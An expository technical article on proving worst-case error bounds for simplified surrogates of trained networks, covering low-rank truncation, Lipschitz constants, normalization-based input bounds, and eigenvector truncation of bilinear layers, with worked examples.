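# Worst-case error bounds for simplified surrogates of trained network weights

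## Surrogates, error norms and bounded inputs

A surrogate is a smaller or more readable function that replaces a trained neural network, or part of one, so that people can understand the original or run it with less computation. A worst-case error bound is a proved limit on how far the surrogate can depart from the original on any input in a stated set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, routinely rely on surrogates. They usually check a surrogate by comparing its outputs with the network's on ordinary data, which leaves other inputs untested. A worst-case bound covers every input in the set, but it is often far larger than any observed error.

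*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies small networks that mimic one part of a language model while exposing a short list of readable features. On a request about cultivating a pathogen, the most active features described pathogens, but on a paraphrase with the same meaning they described workplace culture. Replacing a single word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after to as low as 0.27 in the worst layer of one GPT-2 surrogate, where 1 means identical sets. Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, since it changed its next-word prediction on 21% of the single-word paraphrases. Finding out how much comes from the surrogate requires comparing surrogate and network on the same input.

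### Networks and what replaces them

A neural network is a chain of layers. In the simplest kind, a layer multiplies its input vector $z$ by a matrix $W$ of learned numbers (the weights) and adds a learned bias $b$. The result, $Wz+b$, is the pre-activation. The layer then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the activation, which the next layer takes as input.

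Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which keeps one vector per token (a word or piece of a word) and revises it block by block. Each block contains an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it:

$$H' = H + \mathrm{Attn}(H), \qquad H'' = H' + \mathrm{MLP}(H').$$

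This running sum is the residual stream. At the end, one more matrix turns the last vector into logits, one score for each possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Work on worst-case bounds repeatedly uses four kinds of surrogate. The first, a truncated eigendecomposition, writes a symmetric matrix as a sum of terms $\lambda_i v_i v_i^\top$ (an eigenvalue times the outer product of its eigenvector with itself) and keeps the few terms with the largest eigenvalues. It suits layers whose outputs are quadratic functions of the input.

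A low-rank matrix is the counterpart for ordinary weights. The surrogate replaces an $m \times n$ matrix with the product of an $m \times r$ and an $r \times n$ matrix, with $r$ small, so that only $r$ directions of the input have any effect. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix and $r = 64$, the number of entries falls from about 2.36 million to about 246,000. Pretrained weight matrices are typically not exactly low-rank (Zhang and Saab, 2025, *Theoretical Guarantees for Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks*), so the replacement almost always leaves an error.

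A pruned subnetwork keeps some units or connections and removes the rest. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) treats pruning as replacing a unit's activation with a constant, which need not be zero. The constant with the smallest mean squared deviation from the activation is the activation's average over the sample.

A polynomial can replace a nonlinear function such as the exponential inside softmax. The difference between the two, called the remainder, depends heavily on the interval. For example, $1 + x + x^2/2$ differs from $e^x$ by at most 0.22 on the interval from −1 to 1, but at $x = 10$ the polynomial is 61 and the exponential is about 22,026.

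### Worst-case error and its rivals

Write $f$ for the network (or the part under study), $g$ for the surrogate and $\mathcal{X}$ for the input domain, the set of inputs over which someone claims a bound. The worst-case error is

$$\sup_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert .$$

The supremum is the smallest number that no error in the domain exceeds. The double bars denote the size of the difference, which depends on how it is measured. If two outputs of 768 coordinates differ by 0.1 in every coordinate, the size of their difference is 0.1 by the largest coordinate, 2.77 by Euclidean length and 76.8 by the sum of absolute values. We use Euclidean length below unless stated otherwise.

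Average-case error replaces the supremum with an expectation over inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Most interpretability work takes this approach. For example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a surrogate and scores it by its expected error over a distribution of queries about the network. The mean error on a test set estimates the average-case error, while the largest error on the set is a lower bound on the worst-case error over any domain containing the set. Adding test inputs can raise this lower bound, but no finite number of them gives an upper bound over a continuous domain without a further constraint on how the error behaves between the tested points.

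Computing the worst-case error exactly is usually infeasible. Šíma and Vidnerová proved in *Weight-Rounding Error in Deep Neural Networks* that finding the largest error that rounding the weights can cause is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. In practice, people compute lower and upper bounds on the worst-case error instead. Ladner and Althoff get a lower bound by searching for inputs that produce large errors, and an upper bound by using a verifier, a program that computes a set containing every output a network can produce from a given set of inputs.

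The domain has to be bounded because the error usually grows with the input. If $f(x) = Wx$ and $g(x) = \tilde{W}x$ with $\tilde W \neq W$, then doubling $x$ doubles the error, so the supremum over all inputs is infinite however close the two matrices are. Šíma and Vidnerová note that the error from rounding weights in deep networks is also unbounded when the inputs are unbounded. They restrict each input coordinate to an interval, which gives a box. The other common choice is a ball, the set of all vectors of length at most $r$.

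### One matrix, worked in full

The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector:

$$\lVert W \rVert = \max_{x \neq 0} \frac{\lVert Wx \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

Any matrix has a singular value decomposition $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, where the $v_i$ are perpendicular unit directions in the input space, the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit directions in the output space, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ are the stretch factors. The matrix multiplies the part of $x$ along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and points it along $u_i$. The operator norm is therefore $\sigma_1$.

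Let $W_k$ keep the first $k$ terms. The dropped singular values form the spectral tail, and the error on an input $x$ is exactly the contribution of the dropped terms. Its squared length is

$$\lVert (W - W_k)x \rVert^2 = \sum_{i>k} \sigma_i^2 (v_i \cdot x)^2 \;\le\; \sigma_{k+1}^2 \lVert x \rVert^2 .$$

The inequality holds because $\sigma_{k+1}$ is the largest singular value left in the sum and the squared components of $x$ cannot add up to more than its squared length. So the error on a ball of radius $r$ is at most $\sigma_{k+1} r$. The input $x = r v_{k+1}$ attains this bound, so the worst-case error is exactly $\sigma_{k+1} r$.

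No other matrix of rank $k$ does better. Tulsiani (2025) proves this in *Mathematical Toolkit* by counting dimensions. A rank-$k$ matrix $B$ acting on $n$-dimensional inputs sends a subspace of dimension at least $n-k$ to zero. The directions $v_1, \dots, v_{k+1}$ span a subspace of dimension $k+1$. The two dimensions add up to more than $n$, so the subspaces share some nonzero vector $z$. Since $Bz = 0$ and $W$ stretches $z$ by a factor of at least $\sigma_{k+1}$, the error at $z$ is at least $\sigma_{k+1}\lVert z \rVert$.

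Numbers make this less abstract. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4.5 & 4.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of $W$ are 9, along the direction $(1,1)$, and 1, along $(1,-1)$. $W_1$ is the best rank-1 surrogate, and its error is at most the length of the input.

| Input | Output of $W$ | Output of $W_1$ | Length of error | Bound |
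|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | 0 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | (5, 4) | (4.5, 4.5) | 0.71 | 1 |
| (10, 9) | (86, 85) | (85.5, 85.5) | 0.71 | 13.45 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Suppose all the test data look like $(10, 9)$, with two nearly equal coordinates. A tester would report an error of about 0.7 on outputs of length 121 and call the surrogate excellent. But an input of the same length pointing along $(1,-1)$ produces an error 19 times as large. Both figures are correct, but only the bound covers inputs unlike the test data.

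The average-case error of the same truncation depends on all the singular values it drops, not just the largest. If $x$ has length $r$ and is equally likely to point in any direction in $d$ dimensions, the mean squared error is $(r^2/d)\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2$. The sum is the squared Frobenius norm of $W - W_k$, which is the total of its squared entries. *Low Rank Approximation* (Oveis Gharan, 2025) shows that the same truncation is also the best rank-$k$ choice for this norm. If the truncation drops one direction out of 768, the root-mean-square error is about 28 times smaller than the worst case, because a random vector rarely lies close to the dropped direction. Adversarial or unusual inputs can lie much closer to it.

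### Lipschitz constants

The operator norm covers one matrix. For a function with nonlinear steps the corresponding number is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $K$ such that

$$\lVert f(u) - f(v) \rVert \le K \lVert u - v \rVert$$

for all $u$ and $v$ in the domain. A linear map's Lipschitz constant is its operator norm, and ReLU's is 1. The definition compares one function at two inputs, whereas worst-case error compares two functions at one input. The two meet in the difference $f - g$. If network and surrogate agree at the centre of a ball of radius $r$, and $f-g$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ there, the error anywhere in the ball is at most $Kr$. The rank-$k$ bound is this statement with $K = \sigma_{k+1}$ and the centre at zero. Lipschitz constants also limit how much the later layers can magnify an error that a surrogate introduces early.

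*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), states that the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts. For a plain ReLU network, the product of the layers' operator norms is therefore a valid bound, and it can be computed from the weights in seconds. The bound may be loose, because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is carried to the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1/10, and the next layer does the reverse, together they change nothing. The true constant is then 1, but the product of the norms is 100.

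Finding the exact constant is NP-hard for ReLU networks, but the algorithm in *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes it for networks made of piecewise linear functions. Stopping the algorithm early still gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds.

Some functions have a finite Lipschitz constant only on a restricted domain. For example, $x^2$ has constant $2r$ on the interval from $-r$ to $r$ but no finite constant on the whole line. Self-attention behaves similarly. According to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), its constant grows without limit as inputs grow, and the known bound on a ball rises roughly with the square of the radius once the radius is large. The paper treats this as a minor concern in practice, since a model reads tokens from a finite vocabulary and a finite set of inputs is always bounded. That is true, but the argument does not give the radius, which strongly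 affects the Lipschitz bound because it is squared.

### How to read a bound

Absolute error is the length of the difference between the network's output and the surrogate's. To give that error a scale, relative error divides it by the length of the network's output, either on the same input or at its largest over the domain. In the two-by-two example, the worst absolute error on inputs of length 1 is 1, which is 11% of the largest output. But the surrogate returns zero on the input that causes this error, so the relative error on that input is 100%. This happens whenever a truncation drops a nonzero singular value, because $W_k$ sends $v_{k+1}$ to zero. Such a surrogate therefore cannot have a small relative error on every input in a ball. It can have a small absolute error, and whether that is enough depends on how the output is used, for instance on the margin between the highest logit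 and the next.

A bound is tight if it lies close to the true worst-case error, and vacuous if it is true but excludes no outcome of interest. For example, two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a proof that a surrogate shifts some probability by at most 1.3 is vacuous. A tight bound can still be useless if the surrogate's error really is that large on some input, while a bound ten times too large can be good enough if the true error is tiny. Ladner and Althoff's bracketing helps to distinguish a loose bound from a bad surrogate. For their GPT-2 surrogates, both the certified errors and the errors found by attack rose in later layers, so at least part of the increase was real and not slack in the verifier.

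Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablating the unexplained part of a network, that is, deleting it or replacing it with something neutral, and checking whether the behaviour survives. A worst-case proof instead assumes that the part a surrogate leaves out takes whatever values are most harmful, which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) call "pessimal ablation" in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. If several parts are unexplained and nobody knows how their errors combine, the proof must assume they combine in the worst possible way. Small errors that would mostly cancel in practice can then add up to a vacuous bound.

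A global guarantee holds over the whole domain of interest, such as every input the network could receive, while a local guarantee holds only near chosen inputs. (The literature on Lipschitz constants often reserves "global" for all of Euclidean space.) *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a local example. It tests two attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had classed as doing the same job, to see whether each head's most-attended token stays the same when every coordinate of the input embeddings moves by up to 0.0005. The paper could certify this on all 60 test prompts for one head but on only one prompt for the other, a difference that ordinary inspection of the prompts had missed. The certified regions are tiny, however. By the paper's calibration, a perturbation two to four times that size is still only 3–7% of the way to the nearest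 swap of one token for another, so the guarantee for a prompt does not extend to any other sentence.

### A bounded domain from the weights alone

A global guarantee needs a domain that contains everything the network can receive. For a layer deep inside a transformer, normalization layers can provide this domain, because their formula limits the length of the output vector for any input. The largest activation recorded on a big data set is not a reliable bound, since a new input might exceed it.

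Layer normalization acts on one token's vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $s$ (with a small constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero), and then applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$, coordinate by coordinate:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \odot z + \beta .$$

The squared length of $x - \mu$ is $d s^2$, by the definition of a standard deviation. Hence

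$$\lVert z \rVert = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}} \le \sqrt{d}.$$

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, leave out $\epsilon$ and get an output length of exactly $\sqrt d$. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, keeps $\epsilon$ and finds that outputs fill the ball's interior, mostly near its surface. The gain then stretches the ball into an ellipsoid and the bias shifts it. For GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, the radius before gain and bias is 27.7. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) say in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* that RMS normalization has become the standard choice. It divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without first subtracting the mean, and the same calculation gives the same radius.

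From here the weights do the rest. A unit that reads the normalized vector computes $w \cdot y + b$, and its pre-activation satisfies

$$\lvert w \cdot y + b \rvert \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert \gamma \odot w \rVert + \lvert w \cdot \beta + b \rvert .$$

If $\gamma \odot w$ has length 1.5 and the second term is 0.2, the pre-activation stays between −41.8 and 41.8 for every possible input text. A polynomial that replaces the unit's nonlinear function only has to be accurate on that interval. The rank-$k$ bound also carries over. If we fold the gain into the matrix, truncate the result to rank $k$ and leave the bias terms unchanged, the error is at most $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma_{k+1}$. With $d = 768$ and $\sigma_{k+1} = 0.05$, this bound is 1.39.

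Most current transformers apply a normalization layer before every attention and MLP sublayer. Emadi (2026) notes in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* that this bounds the size of attention's input no matter how large the residual stream grows. Attention then forms weighted averages of vectors it computes from that input, and a weighted average is never longer than the longest vector in it. Bounded inputs to an MLP likewise give bounded activations and outputs. Applying these bounds through the network gives a range for every later pre-activation without running the model.

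The ball contains vectors that no sequence of tokens produces, and the worst input in it may be one of them, so a bound over the ball can overstate the worst error on real text by an unknown amount. Normalization also limits the size of its output but can still amplify small errors in its input. Emadi bounds the Lipschitz constant of layer normalization by the largest gain divided by $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which is 316 for the usual $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and a gain of 1. When a vector's coordinates are all nearly equal, the layer makes a small error in it about 316 times larger.

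## Dropping eigenvectors from a bilinear layer

A bilinear layer multiplies two linear maps of its input element by element, with no activation function such as ReLU, so each output is a quadratic function of the input. For one layer and one output, linear algebra gives the exact worst-case error of a truncated version rather than just an upper bound.

A bilinear layer is a simplified gated linear unit, a kind of MLP that many current language models use. A gated unit computes $(Ax) \odot \sigma(Bx)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The bilinear layer leaves out $\sigma$, which reduces performance only slightly. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small language models and found that bilinear layers did as well as the popular SwiGLU unit in the same training time, although SwiGLU reached the same loss with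 6% less data. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports that bilinear layers need about 4% more batches of data in models with 500 million parameters. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) describes bilinear layers as an unconventional choice for a base model.

### From weights to eigenvectors

Let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the $j$-th rows of $A$ and $B$. Hidden unit $j$ computes the product $(a_j \cdot x)(b_j \cdot x)$, and a further matrix $P$ mixes the hidden units into the layer's output. To study one aspect of that output, choose a direction $u$, for example the one that gives the logit for the digit 5. The output along $u$ is a weighted sum of the products, with weights $c = P^\top u$:

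$$\sum_j c_j (a_j \cdot x)(b_j \cdot x) = x^\top M x, \qquad M = \sum_j c_j\, a_j b_j^\top .$$

$M$ is usually not symmetric, but only its symmetric part matters. The number $x^\top M x$ equals its own transpose $x^\top M^\top x$, so replacing $M$ with the average $Q = (M + M^\top)/2$ changes no output. Every real symmetric matrix has perpendicular unit eigenvectors $v_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so

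$$Q = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i v_i^\top, \qquad x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2 .$$

Each term squares the input's component along a single eigenvector and multiplies the result by the corresponding eigenvalue. For instance, a unit that multiplies the first two coordinates together has eigenvalues $1/2$ and $-1/2$, and its decomposition is $x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1-x_2)^2$.

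So far, the eigenvectors are only another way of writing the layer. The surrogate keeps only the $k$ eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.

### Truncation on test data

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues applied this to image classifiers with an embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear readout, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They used each class's logit as the output direction and mapped the eigenvectors back to pixels. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two matched the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors tended to match strokes that a 5 lacks. On Fashion-MNIST, the leading eigenvectors matched edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

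Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues per digit had a noticeable size, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), reported that keeping ten eigenvectors per digit in a model of width 300 lowered validation accuracy by less than 1%. The drop shrank roughly exponentially as the number of eigenvectors grew.

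These results measure accuracy on held-out images from the same data sets. An error in the logits affects accuracy only if it changes which logit is highest, so the surrogate's logits could be quite wrong even on the test images.

The eigenvalues are better evidence of low rank because they are computed from the weights without using any data, but they depend on training. Pearce and colleagues found that weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced the number of important eigenvalues. The paper's main text reports that adding noise to the training images lowered the rank, but its appendix reports that the noise raised it. The clearest low-rank case was a classifier trained to recognize images similar to one particular "1" or to its photographic negative. It had a single large positive eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector was enough to do the task.

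For language models, the choice of output direction is less obvious. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues used features from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that writes each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a learned dictionary. They tested a 6-layer model trained on children's stories and 12- and 16-layer models trained on web text. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's true activation, and with two, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. One feature in the story model responded to negations such as "not" and promoted positive words such as "good". It had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and the terms for those two eigenvalues alone had a correlation of 0.66 with its activation.

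This is weaker evidence than the image results. Correlation ignores scale and offset, so a surrogate that always returned twice the true value would have a correlation of 1. The main figures also include only inputs on which the feature was active, and correlations were generally lower on other inputs. The correlations also vary with the autoencoder. Training it 16 times as long raised the mean correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The bilinear layer was the same throughout, so its apparent rank depends heavily on which output directions one examines.

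Pearce, Dooms and colleagues also found direct evidence that test images leave important directions untested. They built misleading patterns from a digit's eigenvectors, without running the model, and added them to images. Accuracy fell much further than with randomly shuffled versions of the same patterns. In a model trained without noise, altering pixels at the edge of the image that fewer than 1% of the samples use was enough to mislead it. The paper suggests that one could "plausibly prove bounds" on a layer's outputs from the weights an explanation leaves out; for a single output, the proof takes a few lines.

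### The spectral-tail bound

Order the eigenvalues by absolute value, so that $|\lambda_1| \ge |\lambda_2| \ge \dots$, and let $g_k$ be the surrogate that keeps the first $k$ terms. The error is the sum of the dropped terms:

$$\bigl|x^\top Q x - g_k(x)\bigr| = \Bigl|\sum_{i>k} \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2\Bigr| \le |\lambda_{k+1}| \sum_{i>k} (v_i \cdot x)^2 \le |\lambda_{k+1}|\, \lVert x \rVert^2 .$$

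Both inequalities hold for the same reasons as in the bound for a truncated matrix, but the error grows with the square of the input's length. On a ball of radius $r$, the error is at most $|\lambda_{k+1}| r^2$.

As before, the input $x = r v_{k+1}$ attains the bound, so the bound is tight. The layer outputs $\lambda_{k+1} r^2$ there and the surrogate outputs zero, so the relative error is 100%.

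No other choice of $k$ directions gives a smaller worst-case error. For any symmetric matrix $B$ of rank $k$, the worst error of $x^\top B x$ on the ball is $r^2$ times the operator norm of $Q - B$. This norm is at least $|\lambda_{k+1}|$, by the dimension-counting argument for ordinary matrices.

When the dropped eigenvalues have mixed signs, it is worth tracking the two directions of error separately. Let $\tau_+$ be the largest dropped eigenvalue, or zero if none is positive, and let $\tau_-$ be the lowest, or zero if none is negative. Then

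$$\tau_- \lVert x \rVert^2 \;\le\; x^\top Q x - g_k(x) \;\le\; \tau_+ \lVert x \rVert^2 .$$

Each side of the bound is exact for some input. If all the dropped eigenvalues are positive, the surrogate never overestimates the output. If every input also has the same length $r$, as is nearly true after normalization, adding the constant $\tau_+ r^2/2$ to the surrogate halves the worst-case error.

Take a layer with four input coordinates whose $Q$ has eigenvalues 5, −2, 0.4 and −0.3, and keep the first two.

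| | Radius 1 | Radius 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest output of the layer | 5 | 500 |
| Lowest output of the layer | −2 | −200 |
| Largest underestimate by the surrogate | 0.4 | 40 |
| Largest overestimate by the surrogate | 0.3 | 30 |
| Mean error over the sphere | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| Root-mean-square error over the sphere | 0.15 | 14.6 |

Multiplying the radius by 10 multiplies every entry by 100, so the worst error remains 8% of the highest output. Radii inside a transformer can be large. A vector of 512 coordinates has a squared length of up to 512 after normalization and before any gain, so dropping an eigenvalue of 0.05 allows an error of 25.6.

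### Biases

Many layers add a learned constant to each linear map and compute $(Ax+s) \odot (Bx+t)$. Multiplying this out gives a quadratic part, a linear part and a constant. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues combine all three into one matrix by appending a coordinate fixed at 1 to the input, and Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) do the same in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*. The previous proof still applies if we use the eigenvalues $\lambda'_i$ of the enlarged matrix and the squared length of the enlarged input, so the error is at most $|\lambda'_{k+1}|(r^2+1)$.

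That bound is usually not tight. Rescaling the enlarged matrix's worst direction to make its last coordinate 1 may put the rest of the vector outside the ball or well inside it. Truncating only the quadratic part, while keeping the linear part and the constant exactly, avoids this problem, and the worst-case error is again exactly $|\lambda_{k+1}|r^2$. Keeping the linear part adds little to the description because it is a single vector for each output direction.

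Most of the models in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* had no biases, because leaving them out did not hurt performance. The classifier trained on a single target image did have biases, because it had to compare a similarity score with a threshold, which a quadratic function with no constant term cannot express directly.

### Why random inputs rarely reveal the worst case

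Suppose $x$ has length $r$ and is equally likely to point in any direction. The squared components of $x$ along the $d$ eigenvectors add up to $r^2$, and by symmetry each has the same average, $r^2/d$. The mean error is therefore

$$\frac{r^2}{d} \sum_{i>k} \lambda_i ,$$

which is the trace of the dropped part of $Q$ times $r^2/d$. Positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in this sum. In the example the trace is only 0.1, which explains why the mean error is 16 times smaller than the worst one. If the dropped eigenvalues were 0.4 and −0.4, the mean would be zero. The mean squared error does not cancel in this way:

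$$\frac{r^4}{d(d+2)} \Bigl( 2\sum_{i>k} \lambda_i^2 + \bigl(\textstyle\sum_{i>k} \lambda_i\bigr)^2 \Bigr).$$

The gap between worst-case and typical error becomes very large in high dimensions. If a truncation drops one eigenvector out of 512, the worst error is 512 times the mean and about 296 times the root mean square. For a linear layer of the same width, the worst error would be only about 23 times the root mean square. The bilinear ratio is larger because the error depends on the square of the input's component along the dropped direction. When an input is nearly perpendicular to that direction, the component is small and its square is much smaller. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*: as the dimension grows, the share of directions on which a squared projection exceeds a fixed threshold becomes exponentially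 smaller than the share on which the plain projection does. In 512 dimensions, a random direction has a chance of less than one in $10^{75}$ of producing even half of the worst error.

So random sampling will never find the worst input, but anyone with the weights can compute it directly, since it is $v_{k+1}$. Real data do not point in random directions, so their mean error could be larger or smaller than the mean over the sphere, depending on how strongly the data vary along the dropped eigenvectors.

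### Several outputs at once

A classifer has one matrix $Q_c$ for each class $c$, with its own eigenvectors. The simplest surrogate truncates each class separately. If $\varepsilon_c$ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues dropped for class $c$, then logit $c$ is off by at most $\varepsilon_c r^2$. Keeping ten eigenvectors for each of ten digits gives a surrogate with 100 eigenvectors.

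A prediction depends on the differences between logits. The separate bounds imply that the difference between logits $a$ and $b$ is off by at most $(\varepsilon_a + \varepsilon_b) r^2$, but this can greatly overstate the error. Suppose the matrix for class $a$ has eigenvalues 5 and 0.4, the matrix for class $b$ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.4 along the same two directions, and we keep only the top eigenvector of each. The separate bounds add up to $0.8r^2$, but the two dropped terms are identical and cancel, so the true error in the difference is zero. If the dropped eigenvalues were 0.4 and −0.4 instead, the worst-case error would be $0.8r^2$.

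It is better to form $Q_a - Q_b$ first and then truncate it, because the spectral-tail bound then applies directly to the difference of the logits, is tight, and is easy to compare with the network's margin. *Weight-based Decomposition* gives a similar example from a one-layer language model, where the purpose was readability. The eigenvectors for the token "swim" mostly reflected grammar that suits any verb. When the average output direction of nine other verbs was subtracted, the eigenvectors responded to contexts such as aquatic animals. The drawback is that ten classes require 45 pairwise comparisons, and the 45 truncated differences generally do not correspond to any single set of ten logits.

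For the length of the whole error vector, collect the dropped parts $E_c$ of all classes into a third-order tensor, an array with three indices (one for the class and two for the input coordinates). The worst-case error on the ball is $r^2$ times

$$\max_{\lVert u\rVert = \lVert x\rVert = 1} \; \sum_c u_c\, x^\top E_c\, x .$$

Because each $E_c$ is symmetric, this maximum equals the tensor's spectral norm, in which the two copies of $x$ may be different unit vectors. The exact answer is again one number computed from the weights. Standard software computes the matrix version quickly, but *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* (Hillar and Lim, 2009) proves that computing the norm of a third-order tensor is NP-hard. It remains NP-hard to approximate the norm with a relative error that shrinks fast enough as the tensor grows, or to compute it for tensors that are symmetric in all three indices.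 The last result matters here because a fully symmetric tensor is a special case of a stack of symmetric matrices. *Tensor Spectral Threshold is ∃ℝ-Hard* (2026) strengthens the result by showing that deciding whether the norm passes a threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

The hardness matters little when there are few classes. Hu, Jiang and Li (2022), in *Complexity and computation for the spectral norm and nuclear norm*, show that the exact norm takes polynomial time to compute when one of the three dimensions, such as the number of classes, is fixed. That method is impractical, and the approximation scheme they ran instead handled a smallest dimension of up to six. They also list two upper bounds that are easy to compute. The first is the square root of the sum of the squared operator norms of the $E_c$, which combines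 the separate bounds. The second, which is never looser, is the operator norm of the tall matrix formed by stacking the $E_c$. If one class drops 0.4 along the first coordinate and another drops 0.4 along the second, the first bound is 0.57 and the second is 0.4, which is the exact norm.

The norm of the tensor is at least the largest $\lVert E_c \rVert$, because $u$ may single out one class. With $C$ classes, both upper bounds are at most $\sqrt{C}$ times the largest $\lVert E_c \rVert$, so they overstate the true norm by a factor of at most $\sqrt{C}$. That factor is at most 3.2 for ten digits, but could reach 28 for an output of 768 coordinates.

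Pearce, Dooms and colleagues also describe a truncation that treats all outputs together, without choosing directions. They reshape the full tensor into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of input coordinates, and take its singular value decomposition. On MNIST, the leading output direction separated digits with a strong vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from digits with a strong horizontal one. Dropping singular values from this matrix causes an error of length at most the largest dropped singular value times $r^2$, because the products $x_i x_j$ form a vector of length $\lVert x \rVert^2$. This bound may be loose, because the worst-case vector may not be the vector of pairwise products for any input.

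### Two layers and more

Now feed the output $y$ of one bilinear layer into a second one, and look at a single output $y^\top Q y$ of the second. If a truncated first layer produces $y + e$ instead of $y$, the output changes by

$$(y+e)^\top Q (y+e) - y^\top Q y = 2\,y^\top Q e + e^\top Q e .$$

The first term is new. It grows with the size of $y$ itself, so the second layer amplifies a given error more when its input is large. By the definition of the operator norm, the change is at most $\lVert Q \rVert (2 \lVert y \rVert \lVert e \rVert + \lVert e \rVert^2)$. If the first layer has spectral norm $\beta$ and the part removed from it has spectral norm $\varepsilon$, then $\lVert y \rVert \le \beta r^2$ and $\lVert e \rVert \le \varepsilon r^2$, and the bound becomes

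$$\lVert Q \rVert\, (2\beta\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2)\, r^4 .$$

With $\beta = 5$, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $\lVert Q \rVert = 5$, the error bound after the second layer is 20.8 at radius 1 and 208,000 at radius 10. The largest possible output under these norms is 125 at radius 1, so the worst-case relative error grows from 8% after the first layer to about 17% after the second.

This bound is no longer tight. It assumes that a single input makes both $y$ and $e$ as large as possible, but in the earlier example the output is largest along $v_1$, where the truncation causes no error. If that example is followed by a second layer that squares its input and multiplies the result by 5, the true worst-case error at radius 1 is 5.2, and the bound is four times too large.

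Each additional layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so $L$ layers produce terms of degree $2^L$ and errors that grow as $r^{2^L}$. The relative bound also grows quickly, even at a fixed radius. The table gives the error bound as a share of the largest output the norms permit, assuming the truncation removes a part with 8% of the layer's spectral norm.

| Layers | Growth of the bound when the radius doubles | Only first layer truncated | Every layer truncated |
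|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 16 times | 17% | 26% |
| 3 | 256 times | 36% | 71% |
| 4 | 65,536 times | 85% | 217% |
| 5 | 4.3 billion times | 243% | 987% |

By the fourth layer, the bound for a fully truncated network is vacuous because it is no tighter than the 100% bound for a surrogate that always returns zero. Normalization between layers stops the bound from growing with the radius, but the bound still grows with depth because normalization can magnify small errors.

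One way to avoid these accumulating inequalities is to decompose the layers jointly. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg do this by treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first. With second-layer eigenvalues $\mu_j$, the output is exactly

$$\sum_j \mu_j \Bigl( \sum_i \lambda_{ji} (v_{ji} \cdot x)^2 \Bigr)^2 .$$

In a two-layer MNIST model, each digit typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. But the number of first-layer eigenvectors per digit is the width raised to the number of layers, so two layers of width 300 give 90,000. The worst-case error is also harder to find than in one layer, because maximizing a polynomial of degree higher than two over a sphere is NP-hard in general, as Hu and colleagues point out.

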